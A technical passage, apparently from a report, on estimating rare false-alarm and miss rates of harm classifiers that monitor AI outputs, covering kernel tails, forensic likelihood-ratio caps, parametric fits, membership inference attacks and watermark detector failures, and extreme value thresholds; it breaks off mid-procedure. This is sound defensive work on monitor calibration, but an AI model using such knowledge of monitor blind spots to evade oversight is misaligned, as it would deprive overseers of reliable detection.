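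Adaptive bandwidths make the bumps wider where data are sparse. One common rule sets each bandwidth in inverse proportion to the square root of a first estimate of the density. This smooths out isolated bumps, but it assumes that the first estimate is accurate in the tail and that wider bumps spread the probability correctly. If the first estimate is perfect and the bandwidth is still 0.25 at a score of 1, the bandwidth at 7.5 is about 6.4. The bump there contributes 0.00024 to the survival probability at 12, which alone makes the estimate about 40 times too high. Markovich's *Estimation of heavy-tailed density functions with application to WWW-traffic* combines a variable bandwidth with a transformation of the data.

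A heavy-tailed kernel keeps the estimate from collapsing to zero, but it assumes that the scores have a similarly heavy tail. With a Cauchy kernel (whose tail falls off so slowly that it has no mean) and the same bandwidth of 0.25, the estimate at 12 would be about 0.007, over a thousand times too high. Most of that estimate comes from ordinary scores near 1, because their bumps extend to 12.

Insurance statisticians have gone furthest with transformations, because a few huge claims can decide a year's losses. Buch-Larsen, Nielsen, Guillén and Bolancé (2005) transformed positive data with a modified Champernowne distribution, a three-parameter curve with a heavy tail:

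T(x) = [(x + c)^α − c^α] / [(x + c)^α + (M + c)^α − 2c^α]

M is the median, α controls the tail and c adjusts the shape near zero. The analyst estimates these parameters and uses T to map the data to values between 0 and 1. The analyst then smooths those values with a correction at the edges and maps the result back. Buch-Kromann (2009) found in a doctoral thesis on large insurance losses that the transformation significantly improved kernel estimates for heavy-tailed data. Bolancé, Guillen and Nielsen (2008), in *Inverse beta transformation in kernel density estimation*, added a second transformation that makes the bandwidth easy to choose.

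Transforming the data works by reintroducing a parametric assumption. The final estimate is f̂(x) = ĝ(T(x)) · T′(x), where ĝ is the smoothed density of the transformed data and T′ is the slope of T. If T fits well, everything beyond the largest of n observations falls in roughly the last 1/n of the interval from 0 to 1. That is far narrower than any sensible bandwidth, so ĝ is nearly constant there. Smoothing can therefore correct the curve in the body, but beyond the data it only multiplies the tail by a nearly constant factor, and the tail's shape comes from T′. For the Champernowne curve, that shape is a power law with tail index 1/α.

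The logit assumes less because it has no fitted parameters, but even a fixed transformation affects the tail. *Log-Transform Kernel Density Estimation of Income Distribution* points out that taking logs turns a power-law tail into an exponential one and a lognormal distribution into a normal one. A normal kernel on the log scale therefore gives a lognormal tail on the original scale. Beranger and colleagues (2019) also used a transformation, after noting that kernel estimates can perform poorly above a high threshold. Another option is to keep the kernel estimate for the body of the distribution and join an extreme value fit to it, but this also requires assuming a shape for the tail.

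### Capping the likelihood ratio

Forensic statisticians take a different approach and stop extrapolating. They face much the same problem when software compares two voices, faces or fingerprints and returns a similarity score. A score-based likelihood ratio divides the density of that score among same-source pairs by its density among different-source pairs. *Defence Against the Modern Arts* (2019), a critique of the practice, traces it to the late 1990s. In *From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems*, Vergeer (2026) says that neural networks have made these ratios more important, because a network reduces its inputs to a single score that someone must then convert into a likelihood ratio. Vergeer argues that even the weakest class of such systems is better than no system, but the analysis assumes that the modelled distributions match reality,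 which nobody has enough data to check in the tails.

Vergeer, van Es and colleagues (2016) proposed a limit in *Numerical likelihood ratios outputted by LR systems are often based on extrapolation*. Their method asks how large a ratio can be before one more misleading case would make the system worse than useless. In terms of harmful and benign outputs, it works like this:

1. Take a cut-off t above 1 and flag every output whose likelihood ratio exceeds it. This is the best policy when flagging every benign output would cost t times as much as missing every harmful one.
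2. Set the cost of missing every harmful output at 1. Flagging nothing then costs 1, and flagging everything costs t. Without a classifier, the cheaper choice is to flag nothing.
3. Calculate the cost with the classifier, after adding one imaginary error to each class. With b of n₀ benign outputs above t and m of n₁ harmful outputs at or below it, the classifier is worth using if t · (b + 1)/(n₀ + 1) + (m + 1)/(n₁ + 1) < 1.
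4. Repeat this for many values of t. The highest one that passes is the upper cap, and any larger ratio is replaced by it.

When t is below 1, flagging everything without a classifier has a lower expected loss than flagging nothing, so the sum must be less than t. The lowest t that passes is the lower cap. The 2016 code, which the Netherlands Forensic Institute's `lir.algorithms.bayeserror` module reproduces, tries values from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁷. The Institute's own function also first replaces ratios of zero and infinity with 10⁻⁹ and 10⁹, which is useful because kernel estimates can easily produce both.

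With n₀ benign and n₁ harmful outputs, the upper cap cannot exceed (n₀ + 1) · n₁/(n₁ + 1), even if the classifier makes no errors. This limit is close to n₀ unless n₁ is very small. *Calculating LRs for presence of body fluids from mRNA assay data* (2022) gives a similar rule of thumb: the highest supported ratio is roughly the number of independent data points under the alternative hypothesis. For 10,000 benign and 50 harmful outputs, the limit is about 9,800. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, that ratio corresponds to a 9% chance of harm, so no score would justify reporting a higher probability. Reaching even odds with 50 harmful outputs would take about 102,000 benign ones.

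The cap limits the size of an error but doesn't correct its direction. In the earlier example, it would cut the ratio from 13 billion to at most 9,800. After the odd benign text reversed the top scores, it would raise the ratio from 3 in a million to at least 0.02, but the output's high score would still count as evidence that it was harmless.

### Later tests of the cap

Morrison and Poh tested the cap on voices, faces and glass. They applied it to ratios from two normal curves of equal variance, and compared the results with logistic regression. These are the log likelihood ratio costs, where lower is better:

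| Scores | Normal curves | Normal curves, capped | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voices, mixture model | 0.410 | 0.412 | 0.413 |
| Voices, newer system | 0.357 | 0.361 | 0.261 |
| Faces, mixture model | 0.220 | 0.206 | 0.169 |
| Faces, neural network | 0.167 | 0.143 | 0.104 |
| Glass | 0.242 | 0.244 | 0.007 |

The cap made almost no difference for voices. It helped with faces, where the normal curves had produced some ratios too extreme to justify. It did not help with glass, where the normal curves fitted badly throughout, because a cap cannot correct a poor fit within the range of the data. In simulations with 10 or 100 scores per class, the capped version usually had the largest errors of the four methods tested. But those simulations drew the scores from normal distributions of equal variance, which favoured the uncapped curves.

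The cap looks best when data are very scarce. In one case, the question was which of two sisters had spoken on a recording, and there were five known recordings of each. The normal curves gave ratios as extreme as 3 × 10⁴⁰ for the known recordings, a figure few people would defend. The cap limited every ratio to between 1/5 and 5. The log likelihood ratio cost does not specifically reward avoiding such overstatement, as Morrison and Poh acknowledge, so their table may understate the cap's benefit.

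Their main criticism is of what they call a cliff edge, where all scores beyond the bound receive the same ratio, although a score far beyond it should count for more than one that just reaches it. Counting has the same weakness. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *lir.algorithms.invariance_bounds* module implements a newer way of setting limits, which Alberink, Leegwater and colleagues proposed in 2025, but any fixed limit has such an edge.

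Morrison and Poh left kernel estimates out of their comparison because these overfit sparse data and can make the likelihood ratio fall as the score rises. They prefer logistic regression with a penalty that pulls all ratios towards 1, although they admit that the strength of the penalty is essentially arbitrary. Its ratios keep rising with the score and have no cliff edge, but the developer must assume that the log of the likelihood ratio changes linearly with the score, even where there are no scores to test that assumption.

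## Fitting one parametric family to all the scores

A full parametric model assumes a shape for each of the two score distributions, not just for their likelihood ratio as logistic regression does. The developer picks a family of curves for the benign scores and one for the harmful scores, fits their few parameters to all the data, and uses the fitted curves to estimate the tails.

Fitting a parametric family to all the scores can extract a lot of information from a few harmful examples. Suppose 50 harmful outputs have logits with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and all of them score above a threshold of 0. Counting misses gives a 95% upper bound of 5.8% on the miss rate. If harmful logits follow a normal distribution, the estimated miss rate is 0.13%, because the threshold is three standard deviations below the mean. The standard error of the distance between the mean and the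 threshold is about √((1 + 3²/2)/50) = 0.33 standard deviations, so the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 0.7%. Counting would need about 420 harmful outputs without a miss to reach the same bound.

Fitting a family also greatly reduces the number of benign outputs needed to control false alarms. With 10,000 benign outputs and normal logits, a developer who wants a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 can set the threshold 4.26 standard deviations above the benign mean. Sampling error would usually leave the true rate within about a third of the target. The umbrella algorithm needs 299,572 benign outputs for the same target. The fitted curves also distinguish a threshold of 5 from one of 20 and give a likelihood ratio at every score. But these gains are real only if the chosen family is right in both the body and the tail.

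### The usual families

The normal curve has no upper or lower limit, so it suits logits better than probabilities. If both classes have the same variance σ², and means μ₀ (benign) and μ₁ (harmful), the log of the likelihood ratio is a straight line:

log[f₁(z)/f₀(z)] = [(μ₁ − μ₀)/σ²] · [z − (μ₀ + μ₁)/2]

This is the straight line that logistic regression assumes. The logits may be roughly normal, because the logit of a linear probe is a weighted sum of many activations, and such sums often tend towards a normal distribution. However, the central limit theorem implies only that the absolute gap between the sum's distribution and the normal shrinks. A gap of 0.0001 is trivial in the body of the distribution, but it is ten times the entire tail probability that matters to a developer with a budget of 1 in 100,000.

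The beta distribution applies directly to scores between 0 and 1, with a density proportional to s^(a−1) · (1 − s)^(b−1). When a and b are both below 1, it is U-shaped, which resembles the output of a confident classifier. Near s = 1, the share of scores above s is proportional to (1 − s)^b. For a high logit z, 1 − s is close to e^(−z), so the logits have an exponential tail, e^(−bz). Fitting a beta distribution to the scores therefore assumes a much heavier tail than fitting a normal distribution to the logits. If a = b = 1, the scores are uniform and the logits follow the logistic distribution, a bell curve that looks much like the normal. Scores that software has rounded to exactly 1 break both fits, because their logits are infinite and the beta density there is usually zero or infinite.

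The gamma distribution suits scores that start at zero and have no upper limit, such as −log(1 − s). Its density is proportional to x^(k−1) · e^(−x/θ). When k = 1, the distribution is exponential, and as k grows, it approaches a normal distribution.

Researchers have used such models longest in information retrieval, where relevant documents are also rare and search engines also rank items by score. Swets proposed normal curves for relevant and non-relevant documents in 1963. Manmatha, Rath and Feng (2001), in *Modeling Score Distributions for Combining the Outputs of Search Engines*, used an exponential curve for non-relevant documents and a normal one for relevant documents. Their data came from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which provides relevance judgements for the top 1,000 documents that each engine returns for a query. The two curves fitted most of the 50 queries in one year's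 data. The normal curve usually needed more than 60 relevant documents to fit well, and Manmatha and colleagues attribute the bad fits to the shortage of data rather than to the choice of curve. They may be right, but small samples can't show whether they are. A developer with 50 harmful outputs can estimate the parameters of a normal curve and still have little evidence that the scores follow one.

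Arampatzis and Robertson (2010) reviewed the later evidence in *Modeling score distributions in information retrieval* and found that the exponential curve generally fits only the high end of the non-relevant scores. It looked adequate in earlier work partly because researchers had fitted it only to top-ranked documents. Kanoulas and colleagues replaced it with a gamma curve and used a mixture of normal curves for the relevant documents. Their model predicted precision better than the older one, and the root mean square errors of the two differed by 18% to 29%, depending on the engine and query length. Arampatzis and Robertson favour two gamma curves on theoretical grounds, but warn that this model may be too flexible.

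### Fitting two classes to mostly unlabelled scores

Live traffic provides plenty of scores but few labels. Manmatha and colleagues showed how to fit both curves without any, using the expectation-maximisation algorithm. For normal curves and harmful outputs, it works as follows:

1. Guess the base rate π and the parameters of both curves.
2. For each score xᵢ, calculate the probability that the output is harmful under the current guess: rᵢ = π · f₁(xᵢ) / [π · f₁(xᵢ) + (1 − π) · f₀(xᵢ)].
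3. Update the guess. The new π is the average of the rᵢ, and the new harmful mean is Σ rᵢxᵢ / Σ rᵢ. The harmful variance uses the same weights, and the benign parameters use the weights 1 − rᵢ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

The developer can easily add a few labels by fixing rᵢ at 1 for outputs known to be harmful and at 0 for those known to be benign. If reviewers found the harmful ones by searching for them, the developer must exclude the labelled outputs from the average for π, or the estimated base rate will be far too high.

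Manmatha and colleagues tested the method by converting the scores of two search engines, INQUERY and SMART, into probabilities of relevance and averaging them. Fitting the curves without labels gave the combined ranking an average precision about 6% higher than that of the better engine, and fitting them to labelled documents increased the gain to about 10%.

The algorithm is less reliable than this result suggests. Manmatha and colleagues tried a gamma curve for the relevant documents, which fitted well when they used labels but turned into a second exponential curve when they didn't. Arampatzis and Robertson report that researchers found the algorithm "messy", difficult to tune and very sensitive to the initial guess. It also gives every score equal weight, although the top scores matter most, so adding more low-ranked documents lowers the estimated threshold.

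These difficulties should be much worse for rare harms. One of Manmatha and colleagues' example queries had 83 relevant documents among 1,000. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a million outputs contain about ten harmful ones. The algorithm fits two curves to all the scores together, so the second curve will describe a cluster of odd benign texts if that improves the overall fit more than describing the ten harmful outputs. Fixing the harmful curve in advance from labelled examples is safer, provided the examples resemble the harmful outputs in the traffic.

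### Why a good fit in the body says little about the tail

We can learn little about the tail of a distribution from its body, as the normal and logistic distributions show. The table compares, for a normal and a logistic distribution with the same variance, the probability of exceeding the mean by a given number of standard deviations.

| Standard deviations above the mean | Normal | Logistic | Ratio |
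|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.140 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.0043 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.000032 | 0.00071 | 22 |
| 5 | 0.00000029 | 0.00012 | 400 |

Up to two standard deviations from the mean, which covers about 95% of the data, the two curves give similar probabilities. The probability of a score more than five standard deviations above the mean is 2.9 in 10 million under the normal curve and about 1.2 in 10,000 under the logistic. A developer who fits a normal curve to logistic scores and wants a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would set the threshold at 4.26 standard deviations instead of the correct 6.35. The true rate would be 44 times the target, which means about 4,400 false alarms instead of 100 in the example of 10 million outputs. The opposite mistake, fitting a logistic curve to normal scores, puts the threshold too high and causes unnecessary misses.

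More data in the body can rule out some wrong families. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions. Manmatha and colleagues used it to show that a normal curve was consistent with the 83 relevant scores. But with 83 scores, the standard test rejects a curve only if the gap exceeds about 15 percentage points, and a normal and a logistic curve of equal variance never differ by more than 2.3 points. The standard test is also too lenient when the analyst has estimated the parameters from the same data, a misuse that Arampatzis and Robertson later criticised.

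With 10,000 benign scores, the test would detect a gap of 2.3 points. A hidden mode that makes up 1 in 10,000 outputs could easily exceed a budget of 1 in 100,000, but the test could not detect it because the gap would be at most 0.01 points. Maximum likelihood offers little protection, since a sample of 10,000 would contain about one output from that mode, and the other 9,999 would almost entirely determine the fitted curve.

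Assuming the wrong shape for the benign tail also distorts the mixture fit. If the benign logits are logistic but the developer assumes they are normal, the normal curve predicts that 0.3 benign outputs in a million will score more than five standard deviations above the mean. The actual number is about 115. The second curve is likely to fit these 115 outputs along with the ten harmful ones, which would make the estimated base rate roughly ten times too high.

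### When a higher score counts as less harmful

Two normal curves with different variances can also reverse the meaning of the score. Suppose benign logits have a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 2, and harmful logits have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The log of the likelihood ratio is then

log 2 + (z + 6)²/8 − (z − 3)²/2

Its slope is (z + 6)/4 − (z − 3), which is zero at z = 6 and negative above it.

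| Logit | Likelihood ratio | Chance of harm at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.002% |
| 3 | 50,000 | 33% |
| 6 | 1.5 million | 94% |
| 9 | 50,000 | 33% |
| 12 | 2 | 0.002% |

A logit of 12 is nine standard deviations from both means. Both densities are tiny there, and the harmful one is twice the other only because its curve is narrower. If the developer flags every output with at least a 50% estimated chance of harm, the system will flag outputs with logits between 3.3 and 8.7 but let through one with a logit of 9.

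Robertson (2007), in *On score distributions and relevance*, gives a general test for this fault. If a developer plots the share of harmful outputs caught against the share of benign outputs flagged, the slope of the curve at each threshold is the likelihood ratio at that score. Robertson argues that for any good system the curve should have no dents, which means that the ratio should rise with the score throughout. If a real system had a dent, the developer could improve it simply by shuffling the outputs in that range of scores. With f′ for the slope of a density, the condition is

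f₁′(z)/f₁(z) > f₀′(z)/f₀(z) at every score z.

For a normal curve, f′/f is (μ − z)/σ². In the example, the condition becomes (3 − z) > (−6 − z)/4, which holds only when z < 6. When harmful scores have the larger variance, the condition fails at the low end instead, so extremely low scores count as evidence of harm.

Robertson applied the test to several pairs of families. Two exponential curves pass if the relevant documents have the higher mean. Two normal curves pass only if their variances are equal, and two gamma curves pass for a wide range of parameters. The exponential-normal pair, then the most popular in retrieval, always fails at both ends. At high scores it fails because f′/f is constant for the exponential curve but keeps falling for the normal one. By the same test, two beta curves pass if the harmful curve's a is at least as high as the benign curve's and its b is at least as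 low, with at least one of the two parameters different.

Manmatha and colleagues had already seen this problem in one of their queries, where the estimated probability of relevance fell at high scores. They replaced the falling part with a straight line rising to a probability of 1 at the maximum score, but Robertson finds no justification for this. He instead replaces the dent in the plotted curve with a straight line, which gives every document in that range the same likelihood ratio. This is easier to defend, but like the forensic cap, it means that a much higher score no longer counts as stronger evidence.

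The fault had little practical effect in retrieval. Arampatzis and Robertson fitted the exponential-normal pair to 110 sets of search results from TREC 2004. In the 20 sets with the best fits, the estimated precision peaked at a median rank between 1 and 4, so the reversal typically affected only the first few documents. When they reversed the order of those documents, as the fitted curves implied, average precision fell to between 83% and 96% of its original value, so the curves were wrong about the order and the engines were right. For rare harms, though, the first few outputs in a ranking may be the only harmful ones.

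Forcing the ratio to rise isn't always an improvement. Cummins and O'Riordan (2012), in *On theoretically valid score distributions in information retrieval*, compared how well average precision could be inferred from models with and without this constraint. The constraint helped with two normal curves, made no difference with two gamma curves and made the results worse with two log-normal curves. A rising ratio also doesn't guarantee correct tail probabilities. A pair of logistic curves and a pair of normal curves can both satisfy Robertson's condition while giving false-alarm rates that differ by a factor of 400.

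### A success in membership inference

Normal curves have nevertheless worked well at low false-alarm rates in privacy research. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data. A false alarm occurs when the attack labels a non-member as a member. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued that these attacks should find members at very low false-alarm rates, because confidently identifying even a few people is a privacy breach.

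In their main experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images, they trained 256 "shadow" models on random halves of the data. Each image was therefore in the training data of 128 models and absent from that of the other 128. For each image, they recorded the probability that each model gave to the correct label, converted it to a logit, and fitted one normal curve to the 128 members' logits and another to the 128 non-members'. The attack's score was the likelihood ratio of the two curves at the target model's logit. They added the parts of the attack one at a time and measured the share of members found at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%:

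| Version of the attack | Members found |
|---|---|
| Separate threshold for each image | 1.7% |
| With logits instead of losses | 1.9% |
| With two normal curves | 5.6% |
| With several altered copies of each image | 8.4% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, random guessing would find 0.1% of members. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the complete attack still found 2.2% of them. Another method, which used no parametric family, set each image's threshold by counting, so 256 shadow models could not give a threshold for a false-alarm rate below 1 in 256. A third method extrapolated with cubic splines, flexible curves that Carlini and colleagues say easily diverge beyond the data.

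The logit scale was essential to this approach. Raw probabilities and their logarithms were far from normal and performed much worse at low false-alarm rates, although all versions had similar AUROCs of 68% to 72%. When p was almost 1, Carlini and colleagues had to sum the probabilities of the other labels instead of calculating log(1 − p) directly. Even two parameters per curve can be too many when there are few shadow models. With fewer than 64, the attack worked better with one variance shared by all images, but with 1,024, the shared variance reduced the proportion of members found from 8.4% to 7.9%.

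Fitting normal curves helped only when members and non-members each had one. In a version that used less compute and modelled only the non-members' scores, switching to logits raised the share of members found from 1.3% to 4.7%, and fitting a normal curve to the logits raised it no further.

The experiment mainly tested the ranking the curves produced. Carlini and colleagues found the threshold for each false-alarm rate by counting errors on known non-members, so the normal tail probabilities did not have to be correct. Later work kept the method but acknowledged that it assumes normality. *GLiRA* (2024) fits two normal curves to the logits and says they are approximately right when there are enough well-trained shadow models. *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) describes the normal curves as an assumption that made the original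 algorithm practical, and analyses a more general version.

### A failure in watermark detection

Watermark detectors relied on the tail of the normal distribution. At each step, a common watermark uses a secret key and the preceding tokens (words or pieces of words) to mark part of the vocabulary as "green", and makes the language model slightly more likely to choose green tokens. A detector counts the green tokens in a text, subtracts the number expected in unwatermarked text and divides by the standard deviation. It flags the text if, under a normal distribution, the probability of a result at least that high is below the chosen false-alarm rate.

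Earlier researchers had checked false-alarm rates on only about 500 unwatermarked texts. If none of those texts raises an alarm, the test shows only that the rate is no higher than about 0.6%. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, tested 100,000 Wikipedia texts of 256 tokens each with ten keys, which gave a million results for each watermarking method and setting. The observed false-alarm rates were much higher than the normal curve predicted.

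Part of the error came from using a normal curve. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the tokens are independent, the number of green tokens follows a binomial distribution. The normal threshold for a rate of 1 in a million then has a true rate of about 3.5 in a million. For a second type of watermark, whose score follows a gamma distribution under the same assumption, the normal threshold has a true rate of about 6 in a million. Fernandez and colleagues replaced the normal curve with the exact distributions, which reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

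The remaining error came from repetition. When the same few tokens recur, as in a bulleted list, the key gives the same result each time, so the tokens are no longer independent trials. One ordinary Wikipedia text about a genus of insects contained so many repeated line breaks that its estimated probability was 10⁻²¹. Fernandez and colleagues then counted each combination of a token and its preceding context only once. After this change, the observed rates matched the predicted ones, except that they remained slightly too high when the key did not depend on the preceding tokens.

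Some later work used exact distributions where they mattered most. For example, *Multi-Bit Distortion-Free Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2024) sets its false-alarm threshold from the gamma distribution but keeps a normal approximation for misses.

Watermark designers could make this repair because they had built the scoring rule and could derive its exact distribution for independent tokens. Nobody can derive the distribution of a harm classifier's scores this way. A developer can still follow Carlini and colleagues by using fitted curves to rank outputs and fresh benign outputs to set the threshold, but this method cannot estimate rates too low to measure by counting. Estimating those rates from a curve fitted to all the data requires independent evidence that the curve fits the tail, and a more specialised curve can easily be more accurate. When Jones and colleagues forecast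 rare model behaviours, a log-normal baseline did worse than their fit to the highest values alone.

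## Fitting only the tail with extreme value theory

A curve fitted to all the scores depends mostly on ordinary ones, which reveal little about the tail. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as floods and market crashes, uses only the highest scores. The developer picks a high cut-off u and fits a curve to the exceedances, the amounts by which scores lie above u. Statisticians often call u a threshold, but it is usually well below the score at which the system flags an output.

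A second hump in the middle of the benign scores can't distort such a fit, because it uses only the tail. The method also has a stronger justification than any other way of extrapolating beyond the highest score. A theorem from the 1970s specifies the family of curves that exceedances approach as the cut-off rises, so the developer doesn't have to guess one. The family is the same for normal, logistic, gamma, beta and most other familiar distributions.

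### The exceedance theorem

Balkema and de Haan published the theorem in 1974 and Pickands in 1975. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, state it as follows. Let Y be a score. Under mild conditions, there is a positive scale σ, which depends on u, such that as u rises towards the highest possible score,

P(Y − u > σx, given that Y > u) → (1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)

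for every positive x. If 1 + ξx is negative, the limit is 0, and if ξ = 0, the limit is e^(−x). This is the survival function of the generalized Pareto distribution, and ξ is the tail index.

The theorem does not guarantee that a limit exists. Pickands showed that *if* the rescaled exceedances approach any distribution that isn't concentrated on a single point, it must be a generalized Pareto, as *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (2015) explains. For the exact condition, let b(t) be the score that one output in t exceeds. Some positive function a(t) must satisfy

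[b(ty) − b(t)] / a(t) → (y^ξ − 1)/ξ

for every positive y as t grows, with log y on the right if ξ = 0. In practical terms, consider the step from the 1-in-1,000 score to the 1-in-10,000 score, then the step to the 1-in-100,000 score, and so on. Far enough out, each step must be 10^ξ times as long as the one before. The steps are equal if ξ = 0, grow by 26% each time if ξ = 0.1, and shrink by 21% if ξ = −0.1.

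Most continuous textbook distributions meet this condition. Scores from a judge that returns only five values do not, because all scores above a high enough cut-off are identical. The same is true of scores from a classifier whose software rounds many of them to exactly 1.

| Tail index | Behaviour of the tail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ξ > 0 | Heavy: falls as a power of the score, with no upper limit | Large insurance losses |
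| ξ = 0 | Roughly exponential | Logits that follow a logistic or normal distribution |
| ξ < 0 | Ends at u + σ/\|ξ\| | Scores between 0 and 1 that follow a beta distribution |

Converting scores from probabilities to logits changes the tail index ξ, and so the shape of the tail. Probabilities can't have a positive ξ, because they can't exceed 1. If they follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b, their tail index is −1/b, but their logits have a tail index of 0 and a scale parameter of 1/b.

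### From exceedances to a threshold

To estimate a tail probability, the developer needs four steps:

1. Choose u and count the scores above it, n_u out of n.
2. Fit σ and ξ to the exceedances, usually by maximum likelihood.
3. Estimate the probability that a score exceeds u + x as (n_u/n) · (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ), or (n_u/n) · e^(−x/σ) if ξ = 0.
4. For a target false-alarm rate p, solve for the threshold: t = u + (σ/ξ) · [(n_u/(n·p))^ξ − 1], or u + σ · log(n_u/(n·p)) if ξ = 0.

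The estimate uses counts up to u and the fitted curve only beyond it. Radar engineers have set alarm thresholds this way, and Siffer and colleagues (2017) did the same to detect anomalies in data streams, updating the fit as new observations arrived. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) mentions a more recent use, detecting unusual and adversarial inputs to a classifier.

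A normal curve fitted to logistic scores gave a false-alarm rate 44 times the target of 1 in 100,000. A generalized Pareto fit doesn't require the developer to know which distribution is correct. Its best parameters at a cut-off u come from r(y), the ratio of the survival function to the density. The scale σ is the value of r at u, and the shape ξ is the slope of r there. At a cut-off that keeps the top 1% of scores, ξ is −0.01 for logistic scores and −0.13 for normal ones. With those parameters, the true false-alarm rate is about 1.2 times the target for logistic scores and 2.5 times for normal scores. Sampling error would add to these errors, but both are small compared with a factor of 44.

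In theory, the tail index ξ of a normal distribution converges to 0, but Belzile and Davison note that convergence is so slow that the index is negative for all practical purposes. The fit at the top 1% implies that no score can be more than 5.3 standard deviations above the mean, which is false. A developer who set ξ to 0 instead would make the tail too heavy and put the threshold at 4.9 standard deviations rather than 4.26.

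The theorem also doesn't guarantee accuracy far beyond the data. Like the central limit theorem, it implies only that an absolute gap shrinks, in this case the gap between the true and limiting probabilities among scores above u. If 1% of scores lie above u, an overall false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 is 1 in 1,000 among those scores, so a gap of 0.001 would be as large as the target rate.

### Choosing the cut-off

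A low cut-off biases the estimate by including ordinary scores that don't follow the limiting curve, and a high one makes it noisy by leaving few scores to fit. Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 procedures for choosing the cut-off and found none that was best for every distribution. They doubt that a "correct threshold" exists, because most distributions change gradually from body to tail.

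Many of the procedures rely on a property called threshold stability. If exceedances over u follow a generalized Pareto distribution exactly, so do exceedances over any higher cut-off v, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). An analyst can therefore plot the estimated ξ against the cut-off and look for the point where it levels off. These plots are hard to read because neighbouring estimates share most of their data, and a flat stretch doesn't prove that the distribution fits.

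In Belzile and Davison's simulations, the target was the score that 1 in 1,000 observations exceed. An oracle that knew the right answer usually chose a cut-off that kept the top 10% to 13% of the data, while many automatic procedures returned the lowest candidate cut-off. The best choice might differ for a target of 1 in 100,000, since *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* argues that the model's main purpose should determine the balance between bias and noise. Belzile and Davison advise keeping a smaller share of the data as the sample grows, but at least about 20 observations above the cut-off.

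They also applied the procedures to summer rainfall in Padua between 1878 and 2016, to estimate the daily total that a summer's wettest day has a 1% chance of exceeding. Fourteen procedures for the generalized Pareto distribution chose cut-offs that kept between 34 and 663 of the 3,311 wet days. Their estimates of ξ ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, but their rainfall estimates were all between 108 and 125 mm. This agreement is reassuring, but the record covers more than a century, so the estimates required hardly any extrapolation. A second group of procedures, mostly built on the Hill estimator, gave estimates from 48 to 348 mm. The Hill estimator assumes that ξ is positive, and its result changes if the analyst adds a constant to every observation, so it is a poor choice for logits.

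Another option is to join a generalized Pareto tail to a separate model of the body and estimate the cut-off together with the other parameters. This accounts for uncertainty about the cut-off, but a poor model of the body can then affect the tail estimate, which discarding the ordinary scores was meant to prevent.

Dependence between outputs also affects tail fits. In Belzile and Davison's simulations, correlation between successive observations had little effect on the choice of cut-off but badly biased the estimated extremes unless the analyst allowed for it. The traditional remedy is to keep only the highest value in each cluster. For chatbot traffic, that could mean keeping the highest score in each conversation, which would give a false-alarm rate per conversation instead of per output.

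### Three tails from the same 400 exceedances

Suppose a developer scores 40,000 benign outputs and keeps the top 1%, or 400 exceedances. The fitted scale is 0.8 logits. The developer wants to know how often a benign output will score more than 8 logits above the cut-off, and where to put a threshold that only 1 in 100,000 benign outputs will exceed. The answers depend on ξ:

| Tail index | Chance of a score 8 logits above the cut-off | Threshold for 1 in 100,000, in logits above the cut-off |
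|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 0 | 4.5 in 10 million | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 100,000 | 8.0 |

With ξ = −0.1, the tail ends exactly 8 logits above the cut-off, so the model declares any higher score impossible.

The data are barely enough to distinguish these cases. For ξ above −1/2, the standard error of its estimate in large samples is (1 + ξ)/√n_u. With 400 exceedances and an estimate of 0, the standard error is about 0.05 and the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.1. The table holds the scale at 0.8, but in a real fit a higher ξ goes with a smaller scale. After allowing for this, moving ξ from one standard error below the estimate to one above raises the estimated chance from 2 in 100 million to 2 in a million.

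These estimates are still more informative than a count. If none of the 40,000 outputs scored 8 logits above the cut-off, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 7.5 in 100,000. If the theory applies, the chance is nearly eight times lower than that bound even with the heaviest tail in the table. The best guess is far lower still, but it depends mostly on the value of ξ.

The standard error falls slowly as data is added. Reducing it to 0.01 would take 10,000 exceedances, or a million outputs at the same 1% cut-off. With a million outputs, counting alone could establish a bound of 3 in a million. Comparing models is harder still. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models' tail indices requires at least 1,570 exceedances from each, or 31,400 prompts per model if the cut-off keeps the top 5%.

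The method is little help with misses when harmful outputs are scarce. The relevant tail is the lower end of the harmful scores, which the developer can model by reversing the sign of the logits. With 50 harmful outputs, even the minimum of 20 exceedances would use 40% of the sample, which is too large a share to count as a tail, and the standard error of ξ would be about 0.2.

### Forecasting from the ten riskiest queries

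Jones and colleagues applied extreme value theory to elicitation probabilities, the chances that individual queries produce a given harmful behaviour. Their method avoids estimating ξ by choosing a scale on which they expect it to be 0. For a query with elicitation probability p, the elicitation score is

ψ = −log(−log p)

An exponential tail on this scale means that the logarithm of the survival function S is a straight line. The forecast for n deployment queries then takes four steps:

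1. Calculate ψ for each of m evaluation queries and keep the ten highest values.
2. Estimate the survival probability at each of the ten. By Schwarzer and Niekum's reconstruction, the i-th highest value gets i/(m + 1).
3. Fit the line log S = aψ + b to the ten points by ordinary least squares. The slope a is negative.
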